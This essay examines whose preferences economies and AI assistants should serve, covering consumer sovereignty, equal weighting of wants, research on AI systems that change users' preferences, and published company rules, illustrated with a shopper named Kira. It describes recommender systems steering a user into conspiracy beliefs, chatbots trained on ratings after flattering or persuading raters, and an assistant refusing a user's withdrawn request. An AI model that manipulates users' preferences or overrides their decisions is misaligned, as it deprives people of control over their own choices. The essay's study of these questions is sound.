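A more common fear is that AI will take people's wages, companies will run out of customers, and the economy will shrink. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks this is unlikely. In a 2026 podcast interview, he said that income would have to move to rich people who spend less of it, and that they would have to want nothing more. Interest rates would also have to be unable to fall enough to turn their savings into investment, and governments and central banks would have to fail to fix the problem.

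This is more reassuring about growth than about whom it would serve. Rich owners who didn't want to buy more for themselves could still pay for more data centres, which would keep total spending up even if most people had little to spend.

Imas has a better argument that the economy would stay tied to people. He expects that as machine-made goods become abundant, people will spend more on things they value partly because a person is involved. He told Patel about an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, but the AI print's value did not depend on the number of copies.

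MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) uses Starbucks as an example. Machines have been able to make coffee for years, and Starbucks tried running its shops with fewer staff and more automation. It then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. Its chief executive said that touches such as handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay. If this is typical, people could keep earning money from one another even when machines can do everything else.

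Patel objects that only people care whether a barista is human. People spend some of their wages on machine-made goods, but a steel company run by software has no reason to buy something because a human made it. Money would therefore leave the human part of the economy unless the profits went to people who spent them there. Imas agrees that an AI spending its own money might have no preference for dealing with humans. He also accepts that anyone who wanted wealth purely for its own sake could push the economy towards machines, but he thinks few people do.

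Trammell doubts that people will spend most of their extra money on work done by other people. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that once machines made everything cheap, people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Imas replies that nobody has collected enough data on how much people will pay to keep a human involved, so either of them could be right.

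New goods that people want would at least keep production tied to human wants, even if machines made them all. Some of these goods might be absurd. Alexander suggests that an enormous economy with only a few billion customers might sell them glacier water from Pluto. Imas thinks that the desire for status could continue without limit, because people value some things more when others can't have them. Someone with a perfect virtual-reality headset might still pay a fortune for a virtual sword that nobody else can own.

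An economy could grow for a very long time by selling such swords, while serving human wants throughout. But the buyers would be in the same position as Dana and Eli with their larger cars, since each sword is valuable only because other people go without it. A handwritten note on a coffee cup seems better, because the next customer can have one too. The experiment with 500 prints suggests, though, that the note might be a little less valuable when others also get one.

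## Whose preferences should an economy or an AI system serve?

If robots made only more robots for Hugo, the economy would still serve a human want, but most people would object that it was serving the wrong person. Economists usually judge whom production should serve by the principle of consumer sovereignty, which the economist W. H. Hutt named in the 1930s. It holds that consumers' choices should decide what an economy produces, and that producers and officials shouldn't overrule them. Because the principle is about who should decide, someone can accept it and still think consumers often choose badly, just as a supporter of democracy can think voters often do.

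### The case for leaving it to buyers

The best defence of consumer sovereignty starts from how little anyone knows about other people's circumstances. Hayek used the example of tin in a 1945 essay. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price goes up and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why the price rose. An official who wanted to ration it sensibly would have to find out what each of those firms could use instead.

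Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply this argument to AI. They imagine a single powerful system that infers everybody's preferences, adds them up and plans for the best total. They think the calculation would be intractable, and cite research suggesting that competitive markets can sometimes need exponentially less computing than a central planner. Faster computers may not solve the problem, because the firms and households being planned for would have them too, and would use them to do more complicated things.

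The defence also rests on the concern that people with the power to overrule consumers may use it for their own ends, as the Hungarian officials whom Heller criticized did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect the same of AI. They think "a tyranny of creator values" is likelier than an impartial planner, because building an impartial planner would go against the incentives of every company able to do it.

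The argument from knowledge is stronger for tin than for gambling. Fay knows whether she is tired or lonely, but the company behind her gambling app knows the odds, her losses and the hours when she is most likely to play. When one company holds records like these, much of the relevant knowledge is no longer dispersed. That weakens the case for trusting Fay's choices on the app, but it gives little reason to trust the company's choices instead.

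### One heater, two buyers

Consumers also have very unequal amounts of sovereignty. Suppose a shop has one portable heater left during a cold snap, and two people want it.

| | Iris | Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £100,000 | £15,000 |
| Most they would pay | £150 | £60 |
| As a share of income | 0.15% | 0.40% |
| What the heater is for | Her conservatory | His baby's room |

Iris gets the heater. But if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as Stevenson and Wolfers found, a pound matters nearly seven times as much to Jack as to Iris, and we can estimate how strongly each of them wants the heater:

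strength of want ≈ highest bid ÷ income

By this measure, Jack's want is about 2.7 times as strong as Iris's. But a bid equals the strength of a want multiplied by the buyer's income, so the market gives Iris's want a weight of 100,000 and Jack's a weight of 15,000.

Jack also needs the heater more, but this measure doesn't capture need. If the baby were Iris's and the conservatory Jack's, and each bid the same amount as before, Jack would still want the heater more by this measure, but Iris would need it more. The shop couldn't use the bids to distinguish the two cases.

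The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises compared the market to a democracy in which every penny is a vote. He accepted that the rich have more votes, but argued that in a pure market they got those votes from consumers, by serving them well. Frank Knight thought instead that what people own depends on inheritance, luck and effort, probably in that order of importance.

A better reply is that Jack's problem is his income. If the shop gave him the heater and Iris offered him £100 for it, he might well sell it, buy a cheaper one and keep the change. Both would prefer that, which is a good argument for redistributing income and leaving prices alone. If Jack always bid 0.4% of his income, he would outbid Iris once he earned more than £37,500. But until someone redistributes income, Iris will still outbid him and the heater will go to the conservatory.

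The calculation also compares two people's satisfaction, which Pigou's critics thought impossible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say such comparisons need a moral justification that the theory of preferences can't supply, but they find some easy, such as weighing one person's discomfort in a mask against another's severe illness. The comparison involving a cold baby seems similarly easy.

An AI system could give everyone's wants equal weight instead. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions about rationality, a planner that respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum:

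U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U on the right measures how well an outcome satisfies one person, and each w is the weight that person gets. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that a fair judge would imagine being equally likely to be anyone. With equal weights, Jack gets the heater. Training a chatbot on many people's ratings has a similar effect, because it works like an election in which voters rank the candidates and the points from each ranking are added up.

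Giving everyone's preferences equal weight can also lead to bad results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe users who would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Most would vote for it, but the writers have a reasonable complaint and might deserve a veto. If most raters don't notice that an image demeans a minority, a chatbot trained on their ratings won't learn to avoid such images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people's ratings are evidence about what matters, and that adding them up isn't the goal in itself.

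### Before, after or on reflection

Even a system that serves only one person has to choose between that person's preferences at different times. Ana had the same problem with the watch, but here the system itself may cause the preferences to change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set the problem out formally. The usual mathematical model of an AI system has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a person whose state of mind, θ (theta), can change. Each action may now alter θ as well as the outside world, and each θ comes with its own reward function, so the same step can score well with one version of the person and badly with another. Somebody has to decide which version does the scoring:

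total score = sum over all steps of R_θ(step)

If one way of acting is best by every version's score, the choice of θ makes no difference. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous", because nothing in the model determines what the system should do.

Their main example is Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. The system can leave him alone, which scores zero, or show him conspiracy videos. The first video scores −100, but it turns Bob into a believer, and he then scores each further video at +100. If the system judges each step by Bob's opinion at the time, ten videos score 800 (−100 + 9 × 100). They score 1,000 by his final opinion and −1,000 by his original one.

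Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose opinion counts. The table shows what each would do with Bob.

| Whose opinion counts | Does the system convert Bob? | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Yes, given at least three steps | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Yes, even with one step | Ignores everything he objected to earlier |
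| Bob's at the start | No | Holds him to his first opinions |
| The one he would have had without the system | No | Can't help him become wiser than he would have been anyway |
| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not change how his mind develops | No | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| Bob's now, ignoring the future | No | Encourages clickbait |
| That of one "correct" version of Bob | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
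| Every version's: none may be worse off than without the system | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

The third rule, which looks safest, gives poor results if Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system. It would keep showing him conspiracies, and if he began to doubt them it would try to restore his belief. The rule can also push people away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that served that ambition would encourage him until he became a poet, and would keep encouraging him after he found that he hated it.

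The six rules that can protect Bob look attractive partly because the example is about conspiracy theories. Suppose the system offers opera instead, and the user is Crosland at 18. He has no desire to go and finds the first evening an ordeal, but after that he loves it. The scores could be the same as Bob's. Under the first two rules, the system would take him to the opera. Under five of the other six, it would leave him at home, just as it left Bob alone. The result under the remaining rule depends on whether somebody decides that the opera lover is the correct Crosland. Since the scores can be the same in both cases, no rule that looks only at scores can accept opera and refuse conspiracy theories.

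Carroll and colleagues argue that companies already use some of these rules without having chosen them. A recommendation system trained on clicks over a long period comes close to the first. Common ways of training chatbots resemble the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Several of the rules compare the system with doing nothing, but it's not always clear what counts as doing nothing. Without an AI assistant, Ana would still see watch advertisements, so "how her tastes would have developed anyway" includes the watchmaker's influence. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to define. They also note that people help their friends through changes of heart without a complete theory of how to do it, and they hope AI systems can reach a similarly acceptable standard.

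### Kira's jacket

In January, Kira tells her AI assistant that she wants to stop buying clothes. She owes £1,800 on a credit card, and half of what she buys never leaves its bag. Just before midnight one day in April, she asks the assistant to order a £70 jacket.

An assistant that follows revealed preferences would order the jacket and take the purchase as a sign that Kira wants to see more jackets. The purchase may be better evidence than her words, because she is spending her own money and may know something in April that she didn't know in January. But the method can't distinguish a considered change of mind from a lapse. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize revealed preferences in *Full-Stack Alignment* for mixing people's values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction.

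AI researchers often allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often but not always:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × its value to the person)

The number β measures how reliably someone picks what is best for them. If Kira buys something on nine of every ten nights that she opens the shop's app, the formula implies that buying is worth about 2.2/β more to her than not buying (ln 9 ÷ β). Because the formula treats mistakes as random, a more regular bad habit looks like a stronger preference. More fundamentally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that behaviour alone can't even rule out that someone consistently chooses the opposite of what they want. The assistant therefore needs other evidence, such as what Kira said in January.

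A second proposal would have the assistant serve the preferences Kira would have if she were better informed and more like the person she wants to be. Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's wishes would then agree.

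Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Yudkowsky's proposal as a task for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are very confident they can give it complicated goals. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Although he did not mean it for shopping, some of its distinctions fit Kira well. He calls a person's wishes muddled if, for example, they would not want a banana once they had it but would complain if they didn't get it. Kira might likewise regret the jacket but resent not having it. Yudkowsky also considers how far an extrapolation departs from the actual person. If the jacket is out of stock in her size, Kira would agree at once that she doesn't want to order it. But if the assistant concludes that a wiser Kira would give up fashion and take up gardening,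 she might not recognize herself in that conclusion.

Yudkowsky thought a helpful human should go no further than a friend would readily agree to. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He was less sure that this should bind a superintelligence, which could grant Fred a wish that kills him. He also wanted much stronger evidence for steering people towards a choice than for warning them that they would regret one. On that principle, the assistant could remind Kira of her debt but shouldn't sign her up for a savings plan.

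His proposal would also weigh Iris and Jack differently than the market or an equal vote would. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. For a single person, Carroll and colleagues class the idea with the rules that pick one correct version of that person, and it faces the standard objection that somebody has to decide which version is correct. Here, somebody has to decide what counts as Kira being more the person she wishes she were, and she may see that differently at midnight in April than she did in January.

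Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what a good assistant would do, which avoids the question of which Kira is the real one. They suggest that it doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, helps them understand their options but leaves hard choices to them, and respects their values, which can take priority over an immediate request. It also lets those values change without manipulating them. Such an assistant might remind Kira that in January she asked for help to stop buying clothes, ask whether she still wants that, and order the jacket if she says to go ahead.

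That seems about right, and people already know how to judge an assistant. But the standard depends on whom the assistant works for. A good personal assistant mentions the debt, while a good sales assistant finds the jacket in blue. A shop that provides the software may want it to act as a sales assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for each role. This would give Kira a say, though shops would presumably have more representatives.

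Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to have a better idea of what a value is. Tan Zhi-Xuan helped lead both papers, so the two proposals aren't independent. In one version of their proposal, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for more than its usefulness. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who wants to live healthily cares about having energy and enjoying exercise, and has little interest in improving test results. Kira's assistant might ask what she hopes the jacket will do for her. If she wants to feel more confident at work, something already in her wardrobe might be enough.

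Even a perfect assistant would have to work against a shop's app that earns money whenever Kira gives in. Their more ambitious proposal is for AI intermediaries that bargain for large groups of customers and pay companies according to how much good the companies do by the customers' own standards. A clothes shop might then get most of its money for garments that people still wear a year later. Unlike the other proposals, this would give the shop a reason not to sell Kira a jacket that stays in its bag.

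Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical" and list measuring people's flourishing as an open problem. If a shop's income depended on whether Kira still wore the jacket, the shop would have a reason to influence her answer to the question. Values may also be harder to distinguish from mere tastes or fads than Edelman and colleagues suggest. The council tenants in Miller's study cared a good deal about their kitchen units, which an interviewer looking for deep values might have thought trivial.

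### What the companies' rules require

Two leading AI companies have published rules that bear on Kira's request. In *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to consider what users immediately want and the goals behind it, to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, and the test is whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for computer code may be happy never to learn how to write it, unlike someone who has said they want to improve their programming. Kira, who said in January that she wanted to stop buying clothes, seems closer to the second person.

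Anthropic also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives. But Claude takes instructions from the businesses that build products with it as well as from users. It should generally follow a restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason and little potential for harm. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A clothes shop might tell Claude not to discuss customers' finances, and could cite a respectable reason such as privacy. Claude would then have to judge how much its silence would harm Kira.

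OpenAI has changed its emphasis. Its *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its rules, aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" so far as this was safe and feasible. The version of 29 October 2026 has five central values, one of which is helping people make their own decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and that this means understanding what people want and value beyond the literal request. In one example, a user who earlier mentioned wanting predictable hours is comparing job offers. The model may take that preference into account if it shows that it has done so and lets the user correct it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blogger's comparison of the new and old versions, the model should also check with people who might not endorse their own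 request on reflection.

Under either company's rules, then, Kira's assistant could mention January and would normally leave the decision to her, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant would do. Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. Edelman and colleagues' objection that words such as "helpful" have no fixed meaning also applies to written rules, so a model may interpret them differently from case to case. Kira could test this by making the same request on several nights.

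### Is the reminder paternalistic?

A critic could object that the assistant shouldn't bring up January. Kira is an adult and asked for a jacket. She may have paid off the card, or have an interview in the morning. An assistant that raises her past resolutions treats her as someone who can't be trusted with £70, and the company behind it has decided for millions of people that their more prudent moments should be considered. That company also has its own interests. If it may question purchases for its customers' good, it might start to question the ones that don't earn it a commission. It would then be judging people's wants as Marcuse's tribunal would, while also holding Kira's card details.

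The reply is that a reminder doesn't overrule Kira, because she can still have her jacket by typing one more word. The assistant is also applying her own standard, since she asked for the help. Saying nothing isn't neutral, because it favours her April request over her January one, and favours a shop that may have sent her a discount code at a quarter to twelve.

This works for one reminder but less well for five, or for one that makes her feel ashamed, because an assistant can wear people down without refusing them anything. It also fails if the assistant invents the resolution. Kira said that she wanted to stop. If the assistant had only inferred from her bank statements that she would want to, it would be defending its own opinion. A sensible limit is to remind people only of things they have said, show them where the reminder came from, and let them turn the reminders off.

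Carroll and colleagues' own version of the case is harder. Alice asks her assistant for help eating healthily and tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. If the assistant obeys, her original instruction was worthless, since she gave it because she expected to change her mind. If it refuses, it holds her to a decision she has withdrawn.

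GAMSTOP deals with this by letting gamblers choose in advance how long to bar themselves, and an assistant could offer something similar. Alice might ask for an hour's delay or a ban until the end of the month. She couldn't cancel either on impulse, but both would eventually run out. A refusal is also much less serious while Alice can walk to the burger bar instead. If one assistant handled all her money and every shop required her to use it, the same refusal would be more like a law, and she could rightly expect the protections that go with a law, such as a way to appeal.

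These arrangements depend on the assistant working for the person using it. When OpenAI announced its first tests of advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would go to people on the free and cheapest plans. Iris could easily pay for an assistant without advertisements, but Jack, who has more to lose from a bad purchase, probably couldn't.
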